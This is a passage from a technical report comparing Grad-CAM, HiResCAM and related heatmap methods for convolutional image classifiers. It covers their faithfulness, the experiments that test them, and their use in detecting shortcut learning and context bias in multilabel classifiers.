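Each cell of the map is therefore the sum of the terms the network added up for that location. The proof uses the weights of only one output node, so it holds separately for each label of a multilabel classifier.

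Cai derives the same formula from game theory. A player's Shapley value is their average contribution to a team's result over every order in which the players could join. Here the players are the grid cells, and the result is the network's score, approximated by its gradient. Each cell's Shapley value then equals its HiResCAM value. When a network ends in one linear layer, the approximation is exact for the logit, because a cell adds the same amount whenever it joins.

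Subtracting the Grad-CAM map from the HiResCAM map, both before the ReLU, shows when they agree:

$$H^c_{ij} - \sum_k \alpha_k^c A_{ij}^k = \sum_k \left(\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A_{ij}^k} - \alpha_k^c\right) A_{ij}^k$$

The difference is zero if each channel has the same gradient in all its cells. Global average pooling guarantees this, as the equivalence with CAM showed. Draelos and Carin distinguish three kinds of network.

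| End of the network | Examples | Grad-CAM and HiResCAM | Cells add up to the logit, apart from the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| global average pooling, then one linear layer | standard ResNet, DenseNet, GoogLeNet | identical | yes, for both |
| one linear layer without pooling | networks altered for the experiments below | different | for HiResCAM only |
| several fully connected layers | VGG-16 | different | no guarantee for either |

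Custom networks can fall between these cases. Some developers insert a hidden layer between average pooling and the output. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM still agree, because average pooling divides the gradient evenly among the cells, but the logit is no longer a plain sum over cells. With global max pooling, only the strongest cell of each channel affects the logit. HiResCAM highlights only that cell, while Grad-CAM highlights every cell where the channel is active.

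### Experiments with altered networks

The two methods give the same map on a standard ResNet or DenseNet, so Draelos and Carin had to alter the networks to compare them. They kept the pretrained convolutional layers of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 and replaced the pooling with a new convolutional layer of 512 filters. The linear layer after it had a separate weight for each cell. They trained both networks on 7,087 images with whole-image labels and tested them on the 1,449 validation images of Pascal VOC 2012.

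The distance between the map and the true contributions was measured for each label. HiResCAM's distance is always zero because its formula defines the true contributions, so this result only restates the proof. Grad-CAM's distance was never zero. It ranged from 0.70 for "potted plant" to 2.80 for "airplane" on the DenseNet variant, and from 0.63 for "sofa" to 3.03 for "airplane" on the ResNet variant. Grad-CAM's averaging therefore changed the maps for every label. But the distances have no natural unit, so they don't show whether a reader would notice the change.

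A second experiment by Draelos and Carin bears on that. They showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk the two maps side by side for 250 image-label pairs, without naming the methods. The workers judged which highlight was bigger, which was smoother or rounder, and which was more focused on the named object. Each question received five answers per image-label pair, for a total of 3,750 judgments.

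| Label | Bigger: Grad-CAM / HiResCAM | Smoother: Grad-CAM / HiResCAM | More focused: Grad-CAM / HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 71 / 14 | 52 / 38 | 53 / 26 |
| sofa | 67 / 27 | 70 / 20 | 80 / 13 |
| person | 52 / 36 | 68 / 25 | 65 / 22 |
| bus | 44 / 38 | 47 / 27 | 38 / 47 |
| potted plant | 22 / 68 | 50 / 40 | 40 / 45 |

The numbers are percentages of answers, and the rest are from workers who saw no difference. Workers more often called the Grad-CAM map smoother for all 20 labels, more focused on the object for 18 and bigger for 16. They could clearly tell the maps apart, and they usually thought the less faithful map was better focused.

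For one photograph, the Grad-CAM map for "potted plant" covered only the plant, which suggests that the network had recognized the plant itself. The HiResCAM map also highlighted other parts of the picture. Someone who chose the Grad-CAM map because it looked better would miss the network's reliance on the surroundings.

The error can also make a sound classifier look faulty. Draelos and Carin computed maps for AxialNet, a network trained to detect multiple abnormalities in chest CT scans. For two lung abnormalities, HiResCAM highlighted the lungs, but Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall. A radiologist who saw only the Grad-CAM maps might have rejected the network because it seemed to rely on the wrong organ. Draelos and Carin selected these examples and don't report how often such cases occur.

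The advice in their title, to use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM, matters less for common classifiers than these results suggest. Cai notes that global average pooling is standard in ResNet, ResNeXt, EfficientNet and MobileNet, and the multilabel networks that David and colleagues tested also end with it. In these networks, both methods give the same map just before the pooling step. The experiments are relevant to VGG-16, networks with unusual final layers, and maps from earlier layers of any network.

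### A strip the network cannot use

A test with a known answer supports the argument about averaging. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) modified VGG-16 so that the bottom of the image could not affect its output. They removed the last pooling step, which left a final grid of 14 × 14 cells, and permanently set to zero every weight connecting the grid's bottom nine rows to the next layer.

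As a result, the bottom 54 rows of pixels, or 24 percent of the image, did not affect any score. The network still classified 66.5 percent of ImageNet validation images correctly, compared with 71.5 percent for the same network without the mask.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues made 100 composite pictures, each with one animal in the part the network could use and another of the same class in a strip it could not. They also generated 100 pictures that look more natural, each showing two such animals, one on top of the other. They scored each map by dividing its norm (the square root of the sum of its squared values) inside the strip by its norm over the whole picture. A perfect map would score 0 percent and a uniform one about 49 percent.

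| Method | Composite pictures | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM also highlighted the strip, although they measure real changes in the score and use no gradients. This is good evidence that the problem comes from giving each channel a single weight, however the weight is computed. Taimeskhanov and colleagues did not test LayerCAM, but it should avoid the error because the gradient is zero in the unusable rows. We can't use the percentages from this masked network to estimate the error in an ordinary VGG-16, which has no such strip.

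They also prove that a small, randomly initialized network with more than 20 filters has a positive expected Grad-CAM value in the unusable area wherever the image isn't black. This is weaker evidence because the value there is as likely to be negative as positive before the ReLU, which makes the average positive by setting the negative values to zero.

### From grid cells to pixels

HiResCAM gets a perfect score in this test, but its map still misses pixels that can change the output. Because only the top five rows of the grid affect the output, the enlarged map is blank over the bottom 61 percent of the image. Only the bottom 24 percent has no influence, so the blank area includes 37 percent of the image where pixels can change the output.

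The reason is that each cell depends on far more of the image than the block of pixels it represents. This wider area is the cell's receptive field. A 3 × 3 filter extends the field by one cell on each side. In the five blocks of VGG-16, neighboring cells are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 pixels apart, so each convolution widens the field by 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 pixels. The blocks contain 2, 2, 3, 3 and 3 convolutions, and the four pooling steps between them add 1, 2, 4 and 8 pixels:

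$$1 + (2\cdot 2 + 2\cdot 4 + 3\cdot 8 + 3\cdot 16 + 3\cdot 32) + (1+2+4+8) = 196$$

A cell near the center of a 224 × 224 image draws on 196 × 196 pixels, or 77 percent of the image, but on the map it represents a block of 16 × 16 pixels, about half a percent. In a ResNet-50, the receptive field is more than 400 pixels wide, larger than the whole image.

These figures are upper limits. Pixels near the edge of the field usually matter less, because fewer paths through the network connect them to the cell.

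Enlarging the map assumes that each cell describes the pixels beneath it. Draelos and Carin consider this acceptable because convolutional networks typically preserve spatial relationships. The assumption works well enough that maps usually land on objects, but the proof does not cover it. A heatmap can extend past a train even if the network did not use the surroundings, and a bright cell on the carriages may have gotten part of its value from the rails.

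A CAM-type map describes only the part of the network between the chosen layer and the output. In a network with global average pooling, it can show exactly how much each cell added to the "train" logit, but not which pixels produced that cell's value.

### Saturated features

A gradient predicts the effect of a small change, which can differ greatly from the effect of removing a feature altogether. Suppose the logit depends on a single cell with value $A$, through a hidden unit with a ReLU:

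$$z = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - A)$$

The logit rises from 0 to 1 as $A$ rises from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $A = 2$ the feature is saturated, so small changes in $A$ don't affect the logit. The gradient is therefore zero, and both Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce a blank map. Yet setting $A$ to zero would lower the logit from 1 to 0, so the label's whole score depends on this feature.

A blank map here violates a principle called sensitivity. As *IS-CAM* (2020) states it, if an image and a baseline differ in one feature and lead to different predictions, that feature should get a nonzero attribution. *Integrated Grad-CAM* (2021) similarly argues that gradients underestimate how sensitive the output is to image features. It replaces them with terms based on integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path from a baseline to the actual input. In the example, the gradient is 1 on the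 first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying that by the input value of 2 gives 1, the full effect of the feature.

When only global average pooling and a linear layer separate the last feature maps from the logit, the gradient between them is constant, so saturation does not arise there, but it can still occur earlier in the network. For example, if a channel responds as strongly to one wheel as to two, covering either wheel alone leaves the "bicycle" score unchanged, although the map may highlight both.

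### Other ways to weight the channels

The table shows how the later variants change Grad-CAM's weights. Here, $g_{ij}$ is the gradient of the score at one cell of channel $k$, and all sums run over the cells of that channel.

| Method | Weight of channel $k$ |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | $\frac{1}{N}\sum g_{ij}$ |
| Grad-CAM++ | $\sum a_{ij}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(g_{ij})$, with $a_{ij}$ from higher derivatives |
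| XGrad-CAM | $\sum g_{ij}A_{ij} \,/\, \sum A_{ij}$ |
| LayerCAM | $\mathrm{ReLU}(g_{ij})$, separately for each cell |
| Score-CAM | softmax over the channels of the score for the image masked with channel $k$, minus a baseline score |
| Ablation-CAM | $(z - z_{-k})/z$, where $z_{-k}$ is the score with channel $k$ set to zero |

In the one-channel example, every method that applies a single positive weight to the channel produces the same map after scaling: 1, 1, 0.5, 0. XGrad-CAM's weight is 4/5, which gives 1.6, 1.6, 0.8, 0 before scaling. These values add up to the logit of 4, as designed, but they are in the wrong places. LayerCAM highlights only the top left cell, which is correct here, but it can mislead when there are several channels, as it did in the earlier cat map.

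Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2018) introduced *Grad-CAM++* to keep small patterns visible. In their example, three channels respond to parts of an object and are active in 15, 4 and 2 of the grid's 80 cells. If the gradient is 1 in the active cells and 0 elsewhere, Grad-CAM's weights are 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the smaller parts appear fainter on the map. Grad-CAM++ is designed to highlight all three equally. It can therefore show a second dog, or more of the same dog, that Grad-CAM leaves faint.

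This improvement has a cost in networks with global average pooling. For a channel with average $F_k$ and a positive weight $w_k^c$ in the linear layer, the Grad-CAM++ formula reduces, apart from a common factor, to

$$\frac{w_k^c}{2 + w_k^c F_k}$$

Grad-CAM++ sets negative channel weights to zero. In the dog and cat example, the weights for "dog" change from 1, −0.5 and 0.5 to 0.33, 0 and 0.2, so the map no longer shows the evidence against "dog" in the cat's corner. Unlike plain Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ does not divide up the logit of such a network exactly.

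Ablation-CAM has a flaw that mainly affects multilabel classifiers. It divides each weight by the label's score, so a negative logit reverses the sign of every weight. In the earlier example, the "horse" logit was −0.8 because the cat lowered it. Ablation-CAM's weights for "horse" are −0.125, 1.25 and −0.125 on the dog, cat and sofa channels, so the map highlights the cat as evidence for a horse. This rarely shows up in single-label studies, because they usually explain the top class, whose logit is normally positive. Dividing by the absolute value of the logit would avoid the error.

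### Recent comparisons

Cai compared the gradient-based variants on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and included a control that gives each channel a random weight. The next table shows the average percentage drop in the predicted class's probability for ResNet-50. The drop should be small when only the highlighted region remains and large when that region is hidden.

| Method | Before pooling: region kept | Before pooling: region hidden | Last convolution: region kept | Last convolution: region hidden |
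|---|---|---|---|---|
| random weights | 67.35 | 14.36 | 67.85 | 14.26 |
| Grad-CAM | 13.84 | 43.82 | 16.91 | 38.37 |
| HiResCAM | 13.84 | 43.82 | 18.00 | 37.35 |
| XGrad-CAM | 13.84 | 43.82 | 40.03 | 24.07 |
| LayerCAM | 14.26 | 43.59 | 19.18 | 36.29 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 14.27 | 43.60 | 21.52 | 35.80 |

Just before the pooling step, all the methods far outperform random weights and differ from each other by less than half a percentage point. At the last convolution, which comes before a normalization step, a ReLU and the pooling, every method does worse, although the random control hardly changes. XGrad-CAM declines most, probably because the activations there can be negative and the sum it divides by can be close to zero. So for a ResNet-50, the choice of layer matters more than the choice among these methods.

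On VGG-16, where Grad-CAM and HiResCAM differ at the final feature maps, keeping only the highlighted region lowered the score by 22.67 percent with Grad-CAM and 25.07 percent with HiResCAM. This is weak evidence against HiResCAM, because its maps were also somewhat smaller, which left less of the image visible. Cai also warns that a fake method that highlights nearly every pixel equally gets almost perfect scores on several such measures.

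Cai's comparison also has limits for multilabel use. It covers only the top class of single-label images, and it uses Cai's combined score instead of the plain logit. It leaves out gradient-free methods because they take too long to run. Score-CAM would have taken over 32 hours on ResNet-50, compared with 30 minutes for Grad-CAM.

Two studies from 2026 include gradient-free methods, though each also introduces its own method. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) compares its method with Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM on a ConvNeXt network. On bird photographs, the new method beat the best of the other three by about 13 points in a test that restored the highlighted pixels and 25 points in one that deleted them. Yet Score-CAM's maps had the best average overlap with the animals' outlines, as would be expected if the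 network relied on a few distinctive parts of each animal.

*DD-CAM* (2026), which looks for a minimal set of evidence sufficient for a prediction, tests Grad-CAM and all five variants listed in the table of weights. It describes their maps of chest X-rays as diffuse or fragmented and its own as a single compact region. But a map's compactness is not evidence that it is faithful, since a network may well use several regions.

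Eshghi and colleagues reviewed 57 papers and found no single ranking of CAM methods. Gradient-free methods may be more faithful but require more computation, and studies use different tests, so their numbers are often not comparable. For a multilabel network with global average pooling, plain Grad-CAM just before the pooling step remains a sound default because it is exact there at the level of the grid. No later variant can divide the logit more accurately at that layer, and a map that is exact for pixels would also require going back through the convolutional layers.

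## When a label's map falls on something else

When the map for "train" is bright on the rails, either the map shows evidence from the carriages in the wrong place or the classifier uses rails as evidence for a train. The engineer needs a better map if the evidence is misplaced, and perhaps a better classifier or different training data if the classifier relies on rails.

### Overlap with the object's outline

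Researchers often grade heatmaps by intersection over union (IoU). They keep the part of the map above a chosen brightness, then divide its overlap with the outlined object by the total area the two cover, so a perfect match scores 1.

Draelos and Carin argue that nobody should grade explanations by their overlap with the named object. If a network recognizes trains by the rails, a map that correctly highlights the rails gets a low IoU, while a false map that covers only the train gets a high one. The measure works only if the classifier always relies on the named object, and a main reason to compute maps is to check whether it does. The objection also applies to asking people how well a map fits an object, since they are estimating the overlap by eye.

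Their own results support the argument. The table gives the mean IoU, in percent, on the Pascal VOC 2012 validation images for the two altered networks described earlier.

| Network | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 variant | 29.4 | 28.9 |
| ResNet-34 variant | 31.8 | 29.1 |

Grad-CAM has higher overlap scores than HiResCAM on both networks, although only HiResCAM is exact for them, so ranking the methods by overlap would favor the less faithful one. Grad-CAM's largest lead was for "sofa" on the ResNet variant, where it scored 36.3 percent and HiResCAM scored 28.3 percent. Draelos and Carin tried 49 brightness cutoffs and used the best one for each method, label and network, so a poor cutoff does not explain the difference.

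Overlap with the labeled object becomes informative about the classifier once the map is known to be exact, because errors in the map can't explain a low score. Draelos and Carin interpreted HiResCAM's low scores as a sign that both networks made some use of backgrounds and related objects. On the ResNet variant, the scores ranged from 12.6 percent for "chair" to 45.6 percent for "bus".

This inference needs care, because IoU also falls when a classifier uses only part of an object. A map that covers 30 percent of a train and nothing else has an IoU of 0.30. So does a map that covers the whole train plus a surrounding area about 2.3 times the train's size, but only the second map suggests that the classifier uses context. Thin objects also score low on a coarse grid, which may explain why "bicycle" reached only 15.7 percent. The share of the map's positive values that lies outside the object's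 outline is a better measure of context evidence. If the two train maps are evenly bright, this share is 0 for the first and about 70 percent for the second.

Low overlap is even harder to interpret when nobody has shown that the map is exact. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) compares heatmaps with the positions of defects on semiconductor wafers. Grad-CAM maps from two convolutional networks had average rank correlations of 0.037 and 0.015 with the defects, which is no better than chance. A different method applied to a small vision transformer reached 0.318, but that network's macro-F1, an accuracy measure averaged over the classes, was about 10 points lower. The convolutional networks evidently used some informative signal, but the correlations don't show whether Grad-CAM misplaced it or the networks used something other than the marked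 pixels.

Deleting part of an image to see how the classifier responds measures something different from how well a map overlaps with the regions people marked. *Grounding Image Composition with Label-Conditioned Visual Evidence* (2026) tests a classifier for composition labels such as "diagonal" and "rule of thirds". Deleting the regions that people had marked as evidence affected the classifier much more than deleting random regions of equal size. But masks that covered too much of the image, or even all of it, could cause larger drops even though they overlapped less well with the marked regions.

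### Why multilabel training encourages context evidence

Labels for whole images don't constrain where a network finds its evidence, so the network can learn which pixels belong to which label only from how the labels vary across the training set.

In the extreme case, two labels always appear together. David and colleagues note that a network then has no consistent way to separate them. The penalty for one image shows why. If labels $c$ and $d$ have the same correct answer $y$ on every image, their combined penalty is

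$$-y\,(\log p_c + \log p_d) - (1-y)\big(\log(1-p_c) + \log(1-p_d)\big)$$

Swapping $p_c$ and $p_d$ leaves this value unchanged. If tables and chairs always appeared together, a network whose "table" node responded to chairs and whose "chair" node responded to tables would fit the training labels as well as a correct one. So would a network in which both nodes responded to both objects. Telling these networks apart would require an image with only one of the objects, or an annotation showing where each object is.

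Real datasets often contain very few such pictures. *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* (Singh, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) reports that COCO-Stuff, an extension of COCO that also labels surroundings, has 2,209 images of skis with a person and only 29 without. A classifier that missed the skis in all 29 could still recognize them in 98.7 percent of the images that contain them, and its errors on those 29 would hardly affect the training loss.

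To find the labels most affected, Singh and colleagues compare a classifier's average probability for an object with and without a possible companion:

$$\mathrm{bias}(b,z)=\frac{\text{average } p_b \text{ on images with } b \text{ and } z}{\text{average } p_b \text{ on images with } b \text{ but without } z}$$

If the average probability of "ski" were 0.8 with a person and 0.2 without, the bias would be 4. The measure is directional, so "ski" can depend on "person" without "person" depending on "ski". Singh and colleagues computed it on a held-out fifth of the training data and considered only companions that appear with the object reasonably often.

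The bias score requires no heatmaps, so it is a quick way to decide which maps to inspect. But it compares different photographs, so a high ratio doesn't prove that the person raised the "ski" score. Singh and colleagues observe that skateboards without people appear from more varied viewpoints, which could also make them harder to recognize.

### Shortcuts found with heatmaps

Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM to diagnose a classifier that distinguished doctors from nurses. They fine-tuned VGG-16 on the top 250 search-engine images for each class. The classifier did well on validation images from the same source but reached only 82 percent accuracy on the test set. The maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the classifier misclassified several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. In the search-engine images, 78 percent of the doctor images showed men and 93 percent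 of the nurse images showed women.

Selvaraju and colleagues added male nurses and female doctors to the training set while keeping the number of images per class the same. The retrained classifier reached 90 percent accuracy on a more balanced test set. A change aimed at the suspected cause improved the result, which supports the diagnosis. The improvement does not show that the heatmaps were necessary, since counting men and women in the training images would have revealed the same imbalance.

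Checking how much the map overlaps an outline of the doctor could not have exposed this shortcut. The classifier relied on the wrong part of the person, the face, which lies inside the outline, so the map would still look well placed.

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) used an attribution method other than Grad-CAM and found that a Pascal VOC classifier relied on a photographer's source tag to recognize horses, which put the evidence outside the animal. The dataset's photographs came from Flickr, and those of horses very often carried a copyright watermark (*Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, 2019). Test images from the same source also carried the tag, so the shortcut did not lower the test score.

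Researchers call such classifiers Clever Hans predictors, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues unrelated to the task. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) mentions another well-known example, a classifier that used snow in the background to recognize wolves. A tag has nothing to do with horses, but snow and rails are partly useful evidence, so whether relying on them is a fault depends on the pictures the classifier will be used on.

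### Separating a label from its context

Singh and colleagues tried to make a ResNet-50 recognize objects that appear without their usual companion objects, while still letting it benefit from context. They tested the 20 most biased labels in COCO-Stuff separately on images with and without the companion. The table gives mean average precision, which measures how well the scores rank images that contain an object above images that don't.

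| Training method | Without companion | With companion |
|---|---|---|
| standard | 24.5 | 66.2 |
| leave out images that show both | 28.4 | 28.7 |
| ten times more weight on images of the object without its companion | 30.4 | 60.8 |
| penalize overlap between CAM maps | 26.4 | 64.9 |
| feature splitting | 28.8 | 66.0 |

The standard classifier did far worse without the companion. Context may not explain the whole gap, because average precision also tends to be lower when fewer test images contain the object. Comparisons within a column avoid this problem.

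For every training image that shows both labels, the overlap penalty multiplies their CAM maps cell by cell and penalizes the result. A second penalty keeps each map close to the one from an ordinary classifier trained beforehand, because the maps could otherwise avoid overlapping by moving to arbitrary places. In an example photograph, the standard classifier's "skateboard" map fell on the person, while the new classifier's fell on the skateboard.

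Yet precision without the companion rose by only 1.9 points, so a well-placed map is weak evidence that a classifier can recognize the object by itself. The second penalty may be one reason for the small gain, because the earlier classifier's map may already have covered the companion. Also, once training has pushed two maps apart, their separation is no longer an independent check on the classifier.

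Feature splitting randomly divides the pooled channels into two halves, without constraining the maps directly. When a biased object appears without the object it usually appears with, training replaces the second half with its recent average and updates only the weights on the first half. The first half must then learn to recognize the object without that context, while the second half can still represent context. On images without a person, average precision rose by 24.2 points for "ski" and 19.5 for "skateboard". In example maps computed separately from each half, the first half's map highlighted a car and the second half's map highlighted the road.

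Singh and colleagues also tested their networks on UnRel, a set of photographs of objects in unusual settings. Three of the 20 biased labels also appear in UnRel. On those three, mean average precision was 42.0 for the standard classifier, 45.3 with the overlap penalty and 52.1 with feature splitting. This is encouraging, though three labels are a small sample.

A replication, *[Re] Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* (2021), found less stable gains for attributes of animals. For "long leg" without its usual companion attribute, the original work reported a rise from 18.5 to 29.1 with feature splitting, but the replication measured a fall from 12.0 to 9.4. For "tree", the original reported a rise from 36.5 to 55.0, and the replication measured a fall from 42.7 to 41.1. These results for attributes don't refute the findings for objects, but they are a reason not to expect the method to work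 everywhere.

Another approach is to change the training data itself, as in the doctor and nurse case. *Personalized Generative Models for Contextual Debiasing* (2026) uses the same biased labels and tests, and adds generated pictures to the training set. It keeps only the generated pictures whose labels include the object but not its usual companion.

### Removing the other object

To test whether the rails matter, an engineer can replace them in the photograph, for example with gravel, and compare the "train" logit before and after. A second edit should remove the train and leave the rails. The table applies both edits to the invented train example from the beginning of this report, where the carriages contributed 2.0 to the logit, the rails 1.5 and everything else −0.5. It assumes that a replaced region contributes nothing.

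| Picture | "Train" logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| train on rails | 3.0 | 0.95 |
| train, rails replaced | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| rails, train replaced | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| both replaced | −0.5 | 0.38 |

If the classifier were relying on the carriages and the map had wrongly highlighted the rails, replacing the rails would leave the logit near 3.0, and the empty rails would score about −0.5.

The logit is more informative here than the final label. Replacing the rails halves the logit, but the probability falls only from 0.95 to 0.82, so the classifier still reports a train. The practical danger is that, at a threshold of 0.5, the classifier also reports a train in the picture of empty rails.

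Both edits are necessary because carriages or rails alone might be enough for a high score. In that case, replacing only the rails would leave the score high, and the engineer might wrongly dismiss the map. An image of the empty rails would also score high, which would reveal that the classifier relies on them. Any edit can disturb the score, so it also helps to replace an equally large region that the map leaves dark and compare the results.

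*Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) covers the named object and reads the class score in each remaining cell of the grid. For some ImageNet classes, the background still activated the class in nearly 100 percent of cases in every network tested. Military uniforms, for example, seemed to trigger "bearskin", the tall fur hat of ceremonial guards. But the covering itself can also trigger the hidden class, as it systematically did for the garden spider, for reasons that remain unclear. A realistic replacement is safer than a plain patch, and an effect that survives several kinds of replacement is more convincing.

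Image generators make realistic edits easier. In *PRISM* (2025), a classifier still predicted medical devices after an image generator had removed them from chest X-rays, probably because the devices often accompany a particular disease.

Blurring is a gentler change, and *Explaining Basketball Shot Classifications with Grad-CAM* (2026) used it on video clips of basketball shots. In the 20 clips whose maps were reviewed, the highlights usually covered the shooter and the net. In three fifths of the three-point shots, the maps also highlighted the courtside crowd, though less strongly. Blurring the regions highlighted most often suggested that the classifier relied on them. The study still concludes that looking at the maps could not rule out a shortcut. Finding out whether the classifier relied on the crowd would require changing the crowd while leaving the shooter alone.

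Existing photographs can also replace edited images if the dataset contains the right combinations of objects. Many combinations are too rare, so *Stranger Things* (2026) supplies a benchmark of object combinations missing from natural data. It also applies one test of context bias to five families of recent models. The paper points out that most evidence of this bias comes from older architectures, and the ResNet-50 results above share this limitation.

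### Shortcuts nobody suspected

An engineer who already suspects that the network relies on the rails knows what to edit. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, 2022) tested whether explanations help users who have no such suspicion. They planted a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in the training images of one class. To check whether a network relied on this signal, they added it to clean images that the network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as relying on the signal if it reassigned more than 85 percent of these images to the planted class, and as normal if it reassigned fewer than 10 percent.

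They tested four methods that produce pixel-level maps, including plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation, but did not test Grad-CAM. They compared maps using a measure of visual similarity on which 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. The table gives the range across the four methods for a dog-breed classifier and the tag.

| Maps compared | Similarity |
|---|---|
| relying network on tagged images, and an ideal map of the tag | 0.71–0.88 |
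| normal network on tagged images, and the same ideal map | 0.73–0.81 |
| relying and normal networks, both on untagged images | 0.39–0.64 |

The maps highlighted the tag when it was in the picture and the network relied on it. But they highlighted it about as clearly for a network that did not rely on it, so a network may not be using a suspicious object that its map highlights. When the shortcut was the blurred background, none of the methods reliably revealed it.

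Adebayo and colleagues also conclude that maps of untagged images don't reveal the shortcut. The similarity scores alone are weak support for this, because they were only about 0.4 for three of the methods, so the two networks' maps did differ. But a user usually has no normal copy of the network to compare with, so the experiment with people is more relevant.

In that experiment, 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend using a dog-breed classifier. For a classifier that relied on a planted signal, the median rating was 4 without explanations and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, whether or not participants had been warned about possible shortcuts. The maps raised some doubt but did not lead people to reject the classifier. The median fell to 2 only among warned participants who used TCAV, a method that tests for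 a concept chosen by the user.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanation methods may reveal unknown shortcuts. It introduces a way to compare very different kinds of explanation on this task. A method that scores well may still not help a person notice the shortcut.

Two later experiments did include Grad-CAM, with apparently conflicting results. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a network learned to recognize sheep by a red patch planted in the training images. It then misclassified a sheep without the patch as a cow. The Grad-CAM map highlighted the sheep but could not show the cause, because the patch was not in the picture. The study's own method traced the prediction to an influential training image and highlighted the patch there.

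*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, describes a network that learned to recognize automobiles by a white square in the corner of the image. On images with the square, Grad-CAM's highest point fell on it 100 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent for a gradient saliency map. On images without the square, Grad-CAM's highest point fell on the same corner 92 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for the gradient map. The textbook takes this as a reason to prefer Grad-CAM for detecting shortcuts.

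The result for marked images agrees with the other evidence that maps can expose a visible shortcut. The 92 percent is a weaker basis for trusting Grad-CAM, because a peak in an empty corner does not mark anything in the picture. That figure may also depend on the square's fixed position during training. People and rails appear in different places in different photographs, so if a classifier relies on them, there is no single corner for the map to highlight.

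Adebayo and colleagues advise users to examine images that contain the suspected signal and to compute the map for the class linked to it. With a multilabel classifier, the choice of output node therefore matters. On a tagged photograph of a horse and rider, the "horse" map might highlight the tag while the "person" map shows nothing unusual.

### Looking at many maps together

A shortcut may be easier to notice across a whole dataset. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) notes that shortcuts often change position between images, and that a map may not reveal one in every image even when the classifier uses it consistently. Its method divides images into meaningful segments and summarizes how strongly the maps highlight each kind of segment. The method exposed reliance on a shortcut that a performance test could easily have missed, because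 the shortcut had little effect on accuracy.

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) divides images into blocks and ranks the blocks by their importance in the maps. It then compares three models' rankings over a dataset, using permutation tests to check whether the differences could be due to chance. Because the blocks have fixed positions, this approach seems better suited to detecting a hospital tag that always appears in one corner than a person who may stand anywhere.

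The object outlines in COCO and Pascal VOC allow a simple version of the same idea. An engineer can calculate what share of each label's positive map falls on each other labeled object, then average it over the images that show both. If a large share of the "ski" map regularly falls on people, that pair is a good candidate for the editing test. This calculation can't find a source tag, because nobody has outlined the tags. SpRAy, by Lapuschkin and colleagues, needs no outlines. It groups similar maps from many images, so a person can inspect a few typical maps per group and may notice a cue that no label describes.

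## Testing maps by changing the image or the network

Replacing the rails in a photograph tests one suspicion about one map. To judge a method over thousands of maps, researchers need tests that run without a person choosing each edit. Some tests change the image and measure the effect on the score, while others change the network and measure the effect on the map.

### Covering one patch at a time

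Occlusion is the technique that Zeiler and Fergus used in 2013. The program runs the network on the original image and stores the logits. It then covers one square patch with gray, runs the network again and records how far each logit fell. After it has covered every position, the drops for label $c$ form a map:

$$O^c_p = z_c(x) - z_c(x_{\setminus p})$$

Here $x_{\setminus p}$ is the image with patch $p$ covered. A 224 × 224 pixel image contains 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels, so the program needs 197 runs, or more if the patches overlap. Each run returns all the logits, so the same runs produce an occlusion map for every label.

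In the dog and cat example, suppose that covering a cell sets its activations to zero and affects no other cell. The drops in the dog logit are then 1.25, 0.25, 0 and −0.5, the same values as the dog map before the ReLU. In a real network, the map of drops differs from the Grad-CAM map because each cell depends on a wide area of the image and because covering part of the image with a gray square adds edges.

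Selvaraju and colleagues used occlusion maps as the reference when they tested Grad-CAM's faithfulness in 2017. They calculated the rank correlation between each method's maps and the occlusion maps, and averaged it over 2,510 validation images from Pascal VOC 2007. A rank correlation of 1 means two maps have all locations in the same order of importance, and 0 means the orders are unrelated.

| Method | Rank correlation with occlusion |
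|---|---|
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.261 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.254 |
| c-MWP | 0.220 |
| CAM | 0.208 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.168 |

They concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful than all existing methods. The ranking partly supports this, but the correlations are low for every method. Squaring Grad-CAM's correlation of 0.254 gives 0.065, so the order of importance in its maps accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in the order from occlusion.

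Part of the disagreement may come from the measure. Rank correlation gives every patch equal weight, but most patches of a photograph hardly affect a given label, so their order is close to random. The ReLU also sets every negative cell to zero, whereas occlusion still distinguishes patches whose presence lowers the score from patches with no effect. The correlation of 0.254 may therefore understate how often Grad-CAM found the most important region, but it gives little reason to trust the finer shading in the rest of the map.

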